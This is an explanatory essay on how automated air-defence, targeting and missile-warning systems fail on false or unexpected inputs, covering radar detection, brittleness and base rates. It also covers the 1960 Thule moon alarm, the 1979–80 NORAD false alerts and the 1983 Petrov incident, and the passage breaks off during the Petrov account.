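# How automated targeting and warning systems fail when their inputs are wrong or unexpected

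## How automated targeting works and where its inputs can go wrong

In an automated targeting system, software detects, classifies or selects targets, whether or not a person must approve the attack. The most familiar examples are air-defence systems, which combine radars, computers and missiles or guns to protect a ship, base or city. Missile-warning systems detect and classify possible attacks but leave the response to a government. Decision-support systems gather data and recommend targets or actions to a person who formally decides.

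Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that at least 89 countries owned automatic air defences and at least 154 military systems automated some part of targeting.

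All of these systems use measurements and stored information to judge what objects are present. Even when every component works, the judgement can be badly wrong because a measurement was false, a record was out of date, or the object was something no engineer had thought of.

### From radar echo to missile launch

As an aircraft flies towards a warship at night, the ship's radar sends out pulses of radio energy and samples what comes back. Part of that is the aircraft's echo, and the rest is noise. *Introduction*, a naval weapons textbook chapter on the Federation of American Scientists' site, defines noise as any energy the sensor picks up that did not come from a target. Noise comes from rain, the earth's surface, enemy jammers and the receiver's own circuits. Interference can look like an echo, and heavy rain can hide a real one.

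To separate echoes from noise, the computer reports a detection only when a sample is stronger than a set level, called the detection threshold. Many radars keep adjusting this threshold by averaging the samples from neighbouring distances and setting it above that average. *Introduction to Radar Systems* (O'Donnell, 2002), a set of lectures from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes two ways this averaging can fail. At the edge of a rain cloud, the average includes clear air from outside the cloud, so the threshold is too low for the rain and the radar reports many false detections. When two aircraft fly close together, the echo from one raises the average and can hide the other.

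A single detection is weak evidence of a real object, so the computer links detections from successive sweeps into a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed and presumed identity. Tracking removes most false detections because random noise rarely traces a plausible path for several sweeps in a row, but it does not remove persistent interference. It can also join echoes from two different objects into one track, which then shows a turn or dive that neither object made.

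The system then classifies the track as a type of object, such as an aircraft or ballistic missile. The tests are often crude. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles. According to SIPRI, its software checks whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between two limits that the crew can adjust. These checks do not identify the object. Other systems compare a shape or a radio signal with a stored library. In the textbook's scenario, a receiver on the ship picks up the approaching aircraft's own radar, matches it to stored parameters, and reports an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. A radar too new to be in the library would have no match. A friendly aircraft can also pass a test that engineers wrote for missiles, as a British Tornado jet did in 2003 before a US Patriot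 air-defence battery shot it down.

An aircraft's type does not show whose side it is on, so the ship uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which a friendly aircraft answers a coded challenge. IFF can positively identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, an airliner without the military equipment, or an ally whose set has failed. Crews therefore also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system, but this information is wrong if a flight leaves late.

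The software then ranks the threats and recommends a response. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, estimates where each one will land and may recommend letting it fall if nothing of value is there. That recommendation depends on someone having recorded what is in the area.

In the textbook's scenario, an officer in the ship's operations room is responsible for approving the shot. The officer waits until the aircraft's radar switches from searching to tracking a single target, treats the change as hostile intent under the rules in force, and authorises it to be fired. The officer relies mostly on symbols and reports produced by all the earlier steps, so an error in the track or the library will look like correct information.

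Finally, the computer predicts an intercept point and a missile flies towards it. The target can still change at this stage, because some missiles switch on their own seeker near the end of their flight and may lock on to something else nearby. The sequence can be very fast. SIPRI reports that Rapier, a British system, takes six seconds from detection to launch.

### Four kinds of bad input

The US Defense Department's 2012 definition of failure in an autonomous weapon includes coding errors, malfunctions, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adopts that definition and adds that a failed system may keep functioning "in a very altered way". It helps to divide input faults into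 narrower categories, because a remedy for one kind can be useless against another.

Sensors sometimes give false readings. For example, interference can make a missile appear on a radar screen when there is none. The natural remedy is to check the reading against a second sensor that works on a different physical principle, since whatever disturbs a radar is unlikely to disturb an infrared camera in the same way.

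A system can fail even when its inputs are correct, if its designers did not foresee the situation. Scharre (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that when eight US F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line's location was well known, but testers had never found out what the software would do there. A second navigation instrument would not have helped, because the aircraft's position reading was already correct.

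A stored record can also be out of date. The coordinates an analyst enters for a mobile radar become wrong once the vehicle drives away, and a building can change owners or uses. A weapon that flies precisely to the recorded point has no sensor fault, and better accuracy only makes it more certain to hit the wrong thing. It helps if someone looks at the place again shortly before the attack.

The remaining kind of faulty input is one that an enemy has arranged to mislead the system. Scharre, who earlier helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, distinguishes spoofing (sending false data) from "behavioral hacking" (exploiting a system's predictable responses). Deception can work through any of the other faults, for instance by making a sensor give false readings, but it is a separate category because it does not occur at random. An opponent who finds an input that fools the system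 will use it again when it will do the most harm, so a low error rate in peacetime trials is a poor guide to how the system will perform in war.

### Brittleness

A system is brittle if it becomes sharply less reliable when inputs or circumstances fall outside the range it was designed, tested or trained for. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) applies the term to software that cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tactical situations. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, attributes the problem to algorithms that make either-or judgments and have little capacity for anything in between.

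A duplicate protects against the failure of a worn-out part, but not against a classification program's errors. The maker of a power supply can test a few hundred, measure how often they fail, and fit a spare. If each of two supplies fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one day in a million. But two identical copies of a program that misclassifies one track in a thousand will misclassify the same tracks when given the same data. The pair is still wrong about one track in a thousand, and the agreement between the copies can be mistaken for confirmation.

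A brittle program can follow its specification perfectly and still be wrong, because the specification did not cover the case. A bug, by contrast, is code that departs from its specification. The threshold at the edge of the rain cloud is a small example of brittleness, since correct arithmetic produces the false detections. More elaborate software covers more cases, but Scharre notes that operators then find it harder to predict where the coverage ends. Models that learn from examples have a version of the same weakness under distribution shift, when the data they receive in use differs from the data they trained on.

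Scharre argues that automation carries a risk of mass error that human crews do not, because copies of a system share its flaws. People are idiosyncratic, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This seems right as a comparison of extremes, but it assumes that the people really do differ. Hawley observed that the Army trained Patriot operators largely through rote drills, and that such training leaves operators brittle in the same sense as the software. Crews who have all learned the same response to a symbol vary less than we would expect from their number.

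### Missed attacks, false alarms and the base rate

Any detection threshold can miss a real target or produce a false alarm, a report of a target or attack that does not exist. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Reading — Detection Theory*, a US Air Force Academy course text, gives a common compromise of a 90% chance of detecting the target and a one-in-a-million chance that noise alone crosses the threshold. Achieving both requires an echo about 20 times as strong as the noise for a steady target, and more than 100 times as strong for a target whose echo fluctuates from scan to scan.

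Only a clearer signal reduces the rates of missed detections and false alarms at once. A radar can get one by combining many pulses, but this takes longer. Otherwise, someone has to choose which error to prefer, based on the harm each would cause. Missing an incoming missile may sink a ship, and firing on a false alarm may destroy an airliner. Engineers and commanders make much of that choice in advance, when they set the threshold.

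How far should anyone believe an alarm? That depends on the detector's quality and also on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among all the objects or events the system examines. Bayes' rule combines them. Let b be the base rate, d the probability that a real attack sets off the alarm, and f the probability that a harmless object does. Then

P(attack, given an alarm) = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

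The numerator counts true alarms, and the denominator counts all alarms. As an invented example, suppose a system examines a million objects, of which 100 are real attacks, so b is one in 10,000. Suppose it correctly classifies 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless objects, so d is 0.99 and f is 0.01.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless objects | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
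| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, so any given alarm has a little under a 1% chance of being real, even though the detector is 99% accurate. This happens because harmless objects are so numerous that false alarms from 1% of them far outnumber the real alarms. Detecting every attack would barely help, since it would add only one true alarm. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If only one harmless object in 10,000 set off the alarm, about half of all alarms would be real.

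A second sensor can also help. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the chance that an attack is real when both sound the alarm is about 50%, up from 1% with one sensor. If both respond to the same interference or run the same faulty software, the chance stays at 1%.

In a real war, friendly aircraft can far outnumber enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory panel's count from the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks in that period, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The panel put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one.

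The formula's base rate and false-alarm rate are both uncertain. Nobody knows the base rate of something like a surprise nuclear attack, so people guess, and they guess higher during a political crisis. Engineers measure the false-alarm rate, f, under the conditions they thought to test, and a brittle system may have a very different f when conditions change.

### What a person in the chain can add

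Militaries give operators different degrees of control over when a weapon fires. A system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it in time. Patriot offers both, requiring the operator's authorisation in its semi-automatic mode and firing unless the operator intervenes in its automatic mode. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, a system with a human on the loop fires and one with a human in the loop does not.

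Of the 154 systems in SIPRI's 2017 survey, 50 helped an operator who decided whether to attack, and 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Most of those 49 defend ships, vehicles and bases against incoming projectiles, under human supervision.

A person's most useful contribution is knowledge from outside the system. An officer may know that an airliner passes at this hour, or that allied pilots are on their way home. In Bayes' rule, this is information about the base rate, and the radar echo does not contain it. A person can also doubt the system's classification and wait for another radar sweep or another sensor, which might contradict the alarm.

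Scharre retells a case from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo in which a crew diverted a weapon after seeing what it was about to hit. Two US F-15E crews had orders to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia, and one of them launched a guided weapon at coordinates from the air operations centre. The weapons officer steered it using an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer turned the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar. It is unclear whether the radar had moved or the coordinates had been wrong from the start.

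The officer had barely enough time (about nine seconds), a camera view of the target that did not depend on the coordinates, and the authority to abandon the attack without asking anyone. If any one of these had been missing, the weapon would probably have hit the church. For example, if the screen had shown only a symbol at the assigned coordinates, the officer could have abandoned the attack but would have had no reason to.

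Some systems are designed to include a human check. The US military's C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over bases, automatically marks no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft. An operator then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the sky is clear, and presses a button to permit the shot. How much this check adds depends on whether the operator can see anything the software has not already processed.

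Human control also depends on skill. In Hawley's judgement, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require. Even well-trained people are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to report. Some attacks are also too fast or too large for anyone to check each target. Although Hawley criticises how the Army used Patriot, he accepts a high level of automation against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles, because operators could not keep up if they had to approve every shot.

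## False missile warnings in the United States, 1960 to 1980

In 1960 the US Air Force began operating a radar station at Thule, Greenland, to warn of Soviet nuclear missiles coming over the Arctic. It was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) and reported to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. That autumn the station reported a massive missile attack because its radar had detected the moon.

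### The moon over Thule

A radar measures an object's distance by timing its echo. BMEWS had to detect missiles up to 4,800 km away, and an echo from that distance takes about 0.03 seconds to return. The moon is 384,400 km away, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds. If the radar waited just long enough between pulses to receive echoes from 4,800 km, it would send about 80 more pulses before the moon's echo arrived. A computer that matched every echo to the latest pulse would then place the moon within missile range.

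No equipment had broken. Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, a history from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, attribute the detection to the radar's great power and large antenna. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, notes that no one had considered the problem during the design. The threat level in the station's reports rose quickly from the lowest to the highest. The stated certainty, 99.9% in Wright's account, could only cover the kinds of object the designers had thought of.

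NORAD had to speak to the radar site by telephone before it could alert the president or the bombers. An Air Force captain at Thule suspected a malfunction, asked for time, and switched off the transmitter for the sector producing the alarms. When the echoes stopped, the captain concluded that they came from the moon. Missile echoes would also have stopped, but almost at once, whereas the moon's would have kept arriving for two and a half seconds. The captain may have used that delay to tell them apart, although Stone and Banner do not mention it.

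Other accounts credit different people. In Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, bombers wait on the runways while Brainerd Holmes, the engineer in charge of BMEWS at the contractor RCA, works out the answer by telephone from home. A popular retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, credits Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, who reasoned that the Soviets would not launch a massive strike while their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York. If this account is true, Slemon relied on information that the radar could not supply. Khrushchev was in New York in early October, so the story fits Wright's date of 5 October but not Stone and Banner's of 6 September.

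RCA proposed a test of each object's path that removed most of the false alarms caused by the moon. A visiting engineer from Lincoln Laboratory then suggested changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds, so that the receiver would be tuned to a different frequency by the time the moon's echo came back. The Air Force adopted the idea in 1961, and the moon caused no more false alarms.

### Satellites, radars and conference calls

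In 1960 NORAD had no other type of sensor to check its radar against. By the late 1970s it also had satellites that detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this pairing "dual phenomenology". Each kind of sensor can independently check the other. If a satellite picked up rocket-like heat from something on the ground, radar would not then detect an object on a missile's path, and if radar picked up an echo from the moon, the satellites would not detect a rocket motor.

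The order of detections is another way to check a warning. In a real attack, the satellites would report first. The coastal PAVE PAWS radars would detect missiles from submarines within minutes, and BMEWS would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after launch. The PARCS radar would detect intercontinental missiles only near the end of their half-hour flight. In June 1978, a computer mistake at PARCS set off an alarm. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, judged an attack very unlikely from the start because sensors earlier in the sequence should have reported it first (Odom 1978, *Daily Report Item*).

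Duty officers at four command posts discussed possible launches by telephone in a Missile Display Conference. The posts were NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior people joined a Threat Assessment Conference, and steps began to protect aircraft and command posts. A Missile Attack Conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences of all three types.

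| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile Display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack | 0 | 0 |

None of these events was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right every time. All the routine conferences followed a real physical signal or a change to the sensors. The senators' count is also incomplete, because before June 1980 nobody kept records of false data that began inside a computer or a communications line. NORAD's spokesmen thought such false data might occur two or three times a year.

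Real objects set off two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reported that the radar predicted with high confidence an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officers reached Odom at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

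The threat assessment conference on 15 March 1980 followed a real missile launch. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the Soviet Union had launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and that the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Faults in NORAD's own computers caused the other two conferences.

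### Simulated attacks on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing a new computer system, the 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated data passed into the live warning display and from there to SAC and the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive's 2020 collection, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. All the screens drew on the same computers, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack.

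Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), an introduction to declassified documents, calls this a distortion, because the software was already running as a test and crossed into live warnings for reasons nobody could explain. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote that engineers could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). The deeper mistake was testing on the live system. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

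*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed sensor readings that would have been impossible in a real mass attack. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars, also working, had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Brown wrote that the whole evaluation took under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports three minutes of test data and eight minutes until NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The times may differ because the accounts use different end points.

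Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Accounts conflict about how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft moved and that no US nuclear force received orders to raise its alert. Brown's account is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the event and from official reports, although as defence secretary he also had reasons to reassure Carter.

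Brown added that a recurrence was now impossible, because nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data twice entered the network as real. On 5 March 1980, engineers were running simulations at a new PAVE PAWS site on the West Coast that was not yet in service. The site's computer treated one simulated target as real, and the report went to NORAD, which called a Missile Display Conference a minute later. The computer had matched data to the wrong object, as ordinary air-defence radars do when they make tracking errors, but in this case one of the objects was a simulation stored on tape.

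The next day, during a test, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and transmitted simulated data as real. The papers in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) differ on whether the operator erred or followed a wrong order. Everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test and was already on a shared telephone line, so they recognised the mistake at once, and no forces reacted.

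In 1981, Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the remedy, a separate test facility in Colorado Springs. The facility let engineers test software on a copy of the NORAD system instead of on the system itself. GAO's report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, puts the facility's cost at $16 million.

### The chip that wrote twos

NORAD's computers continuously sent a message to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer, the small computer that assembled the message, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so that 000 might become 002 or 200.

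NORAD's main computer had the correct numbers throughout, and NORAD's own screens, which received them by a different route, never displayed the false missiles. But no program compared the outgoing message with the main computer's figures, and no screen at NORAD displayed what the other posts were receiving. The test message differed from an attack warning by only a few digits, so it needed a better check than most. GAO blamed the failure on "insufficient software checks" of outgoing warnings.

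The usual check is a number that the sender calculates from the message's contents and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. This check would have missed the error if the multiplexer had calculated the number after the chip inserted the twos, because the number would have matched the wrong message. After the June alarms, NORAD installed a check of this type that covered the entire path.

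The first false counts appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen displayed 2,020 missiles and the reserve centre's 9,000. They lasted six seconds, and nobody raised an alert. The long alarm came early on 3 June. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from documents that disagree on several details. The sequence was roughly this:

| Minutes from first alarm | False display | Response |
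| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | SAC telephones NORAD, which has detected nothing |
| 2 | | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3–4 | SAC's screen clears | NORAD reports all clear; crews stop engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 14 | Pentagon, soon after: 220 intercontinental missiles, all already landed | Pentagon calls a Missile Display Conference |
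| 15 | | NORAD judges the data false |
| 24 | | Pentagon calls a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 32–33 | | The conference and then SAC's alert end |

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the counts followed no pattern that a launch would produce, and each post was receiving different numbers. These clues made the June data easier to dismiss than the November simulation, which engineers had written to resemble a Soviet attack. A chip that sent the same plausible number to every post would have left the officers with only the first clue, the lack of sensor detections.

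It is hard to see why the Pentagon called the more serious conference nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. Hart and Goldwater say it was meant to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls this explanation far too generous, and the sequence of events supports that criticism, because the conference triggered routine precautions that led the Pacific aircraft to take off. The aircraft stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive.

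NORAD installed a software trap for the error, then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which Brown sent to Carter the next day, says that SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display. NORAD had dismissed the data within about four minutes.

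Investigators concluded, with some doubt, that the chip was the cause. A fault that wrote only twos does not easily explain the counts of 9,000 and 6. Defense Secretary Harold Brown later told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again.

The changes did not depend on whether the chip was at fault. NORAD moved to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which avoids two identical copies making the same mistake. It gave the line-check message a separate format with no field for missile numbers, and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts. The command posts also kept a telephone circuit open. SAC's duty officer had previously had to alert the crews on any indication of attack, but under most conditions now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

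Sources disagree about the date of the best-known story about these alarms. Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defence secretary, wrote in 1996 that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the story to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019) and Wright's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (2016) date it to 3 June 1980.

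June fits the hour of the call better, and 2,200 is the kind of number the chip would have produced, but it is not among the counts recorded for that night. Two days after the alarm, Brzezinski (1980) sent the defence secretary a White House fact sheet about it, with no mention of a call in either his message or the fact sheet. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and did not witness the call. Brzezinski may have combined several alarms in memory, and the call may not have taken place in the form Gates describes.

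### The limits of independent confirmation

Independent confirmation worked in November and June because the false data entered the system after the sensors, so officers could compare NORAD's processed display with the data coming directly from the satellites and radars. A false attack would pass that check only if the heat sensors and radars were wrong at the same time and in a consistent way, which random faults are very unlikely to cause.

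The comparison is weaker when the error enters at a sensor. On 6 March the simulated data came from a satellite ground station, so the direct satellite feed was also false. Only the radars could have contradicted it, and a radar that detects nothing is weak evidence against an attack until a missile would have come into view, which takes several minutes for an intercontinental missile. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who had to judge a satellite alarm in 1983, faced a similar wait. A missile from a nearby submarine might leave almost no time to check the warning against another sensor.

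A second sensor also cannot show what a launch is for. In March 1980 the Soviet missiles were real, and more sensors would only have confirmed them. Officers needed a better estimate of the flight path and some knowledge of how the Soviet navy trained.

A rule that reduces false alarms by requiring both kinds of sensor to agree might also miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater warned that missiles from submarines could destroy many of the ground-based sensors early in an attack, leaving them unable to confirm it. Comparing sensors also helps only if people check the results before they act. On 3 June, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft within two minutes, even though it had direct data from the satellites and PAVE PAWS, none of which indicated an attack.

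### Brown's assurance and its critics

In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter on 13 June that there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer information would lead to irretrievable action. He said the automated parts of the system would sometimes give misleading results, but "human safeguards" would catch them. Starting a bomber's engines was a precaution that crews practised often, and it could save the aircraft if an attack was real. Brown said that SAC had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock in earlier decades, and that it could keep them on the ground only if crews responded to every warning, however unlikely it was to be real.

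Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They found that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war, and called SAC's response prudent. Their worry about the officers was nearly the opposite of the critics'. They had noticed "an air of confusion" after officers dismissed the data on 3 June, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Brown also wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

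Critics reply that the alerts were dangerous even though nobody was about to launch missiles. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have gone further if a false alarm had come during a crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. Wright adds that the Soviets were testing 50 to 60 missiles a year. If the tests came at random, the chance of one falling in any given half-hour was about 1 in 300. A crisis seems the more serious possibility, because it can last for weeks and would make everyone more likely to believe a false warning.

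The Soviet Union might also have reacted to the American alerts. After the November alarm, its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in June 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, a US defence official could only express hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards. The danger is plausible, but the documents do not show that it arose, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected the November alert before newspapers reported it.

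In 1979 the US war plan had recently gained an option to launch land-based missiles while an attack was still on its way. This left a president less time to decide, so a few minutes of confusion mattered more. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom opposed relying on the option because the warning systems were "just not good enough". Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former missile launch officer, argued that it weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way or had already landed.

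Brown's evidence shows that trained officers recognised several false alarms within minutes, in peacetime, when the sensors were working and detected nothing. That is a narrower claim than "no chance". Brown conceded in July that an unrelated malfunction might someday produce another false alert. In 1985, GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The Air Force's own actions support the critics on the bombers. Brown had presented the engine starts as unavoidable if aircraft were kept on the ground. But by October SAC had told its duty officers to check the direct sensor data first in most cases, while still keeping the bombers on the ground.

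## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the argument from near misses

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union. A satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The false data came from the sensor itself, whereas in most of the American alarms it had entered the system after the sensors, so officers could dismiss it by checking the sensors' readings. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, reported the Soviet alarm as false. Many people have since cited his decision as proof that a person must assess any warning before nuclear weapons are launched in response.

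### Looking for missiles at the edge of the Earth

An infrared satellite that looks straight down at a missile field has to distinguish the glow of a rocket motor from sunlight reflected by cloud and snow. American satellites looked down and used onboard processing to remove most of this bright background. The Soviet satellites, called Oko ("eye"), were designed to avoid it by looking across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space.

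Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, calculates that a satellite has this view only while it is less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's motor burns out. The Soviet Union therefore used an elongated orbit that ran from about 600 km above the Earth to about 39,700 km. A satellite moves slowly near the top of such an orbit, so once a day, when the top lay over northern Europe, it could watch the American missile fields for about six hours. Four satellites could keep a continuous watch, and the full design had nine.

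A satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays over one point on the equator, can watch all day. But one placed to look down on the United States would have been out of sight of ground stations on Soviet territory, and early Soviet satellites failed too quickly to justify the higher launch cost. Western analysts usually blamed the sideways view on a lack of good Soviet sensors. Podvig agrees that this was part of the reason, but adds that the military wanted warning only of launches from American land bases, so the satellites did not need to watch the whole planet.

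Looking sideways also reduced the unwanted sunlight that reached the sensors. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that the sensors responded to narrow infrared bands in which hot water vapour and carbon dioxide glow strongly. The same gases absorb those bands when they are cold. Sunlight reflecting off low cloud had to cross a long stretch of cold air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed most of it. The air also blocked the infrared light from a missile's exhaust until the missile had climbed to between 10 and 40 km, depending on the band. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning in return for fewer false alarms.

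The satellites were unreliable, and only seven of the first 13 worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The system had seven satellites when it went on combat duty in 1982, so for part of each day only one had the missile fields in view.

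### Sunlight on high cloud

On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, monitoring the missile field around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The satellite, the missile field and the sun were in line when the siren sounded, according to a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues.

Cloud normally scatters sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one point. But near the autumn equinox, the sun was positioned so that high cloud could reflect its light towards the satellite like a mirror. High cloud also lies above most of the air that would have absorbed this light, so the reflection dimmed little on its long sideways path. The sensor registered a bright infrared source above a missile field, where a missile would appear. As successive patches of cloud reflected the light, the computer counted five launches.

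Forden and colleagues call the high-cloud explanation a guess. Podvig attributes the fault to software that could not properly handle reflections from the sun. The two accounts are compatible. The sensor correctly recorded strong infrared light, and the program misidentified its source.

It is unclear how unexpected the reflection was. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that it may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service. But according to Podvig, the designers planned for several satellites to watch the same area at once, partly so that sunlight and reflections could not blind all of them together. They had apparently not prepared for glare that looked like a missile.

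In 1984 the Soviet Union placed an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, which gave a second view of the missile fields. A radar would have been a more independent check, because the new satellite used the same kind of infrared sensor as the earlier ones. But the second view was good enough for this particular fault, since a reflection that reached one satellite would miss the other.

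### Petrov's decision

Petrov had helped design and install the command centre. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls a siren, a red screen with the word "launch", and a computer that rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the display changed from a launch warning to a missile strike warning.

Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alert. The best was that it showed only five missiles. His training had taught him that an American attack would begin with a massive strike, and five missiles would do little damage while inviting retaliation. He also distrusted the new satellite system. The alert had to pass 28 or 29 automatic checks, and he wasn't sure a real target could have passed them all under those conditions.

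Another group of operators told him they had seen no missiles. The BBC calls them satellite radar operators, but they were probably watching pictures from small telescopes, which Podvig says each satellite carried as an extra channel. Their check was useful but not independent, because the telescopes viewed the same cloud from the same satellite.

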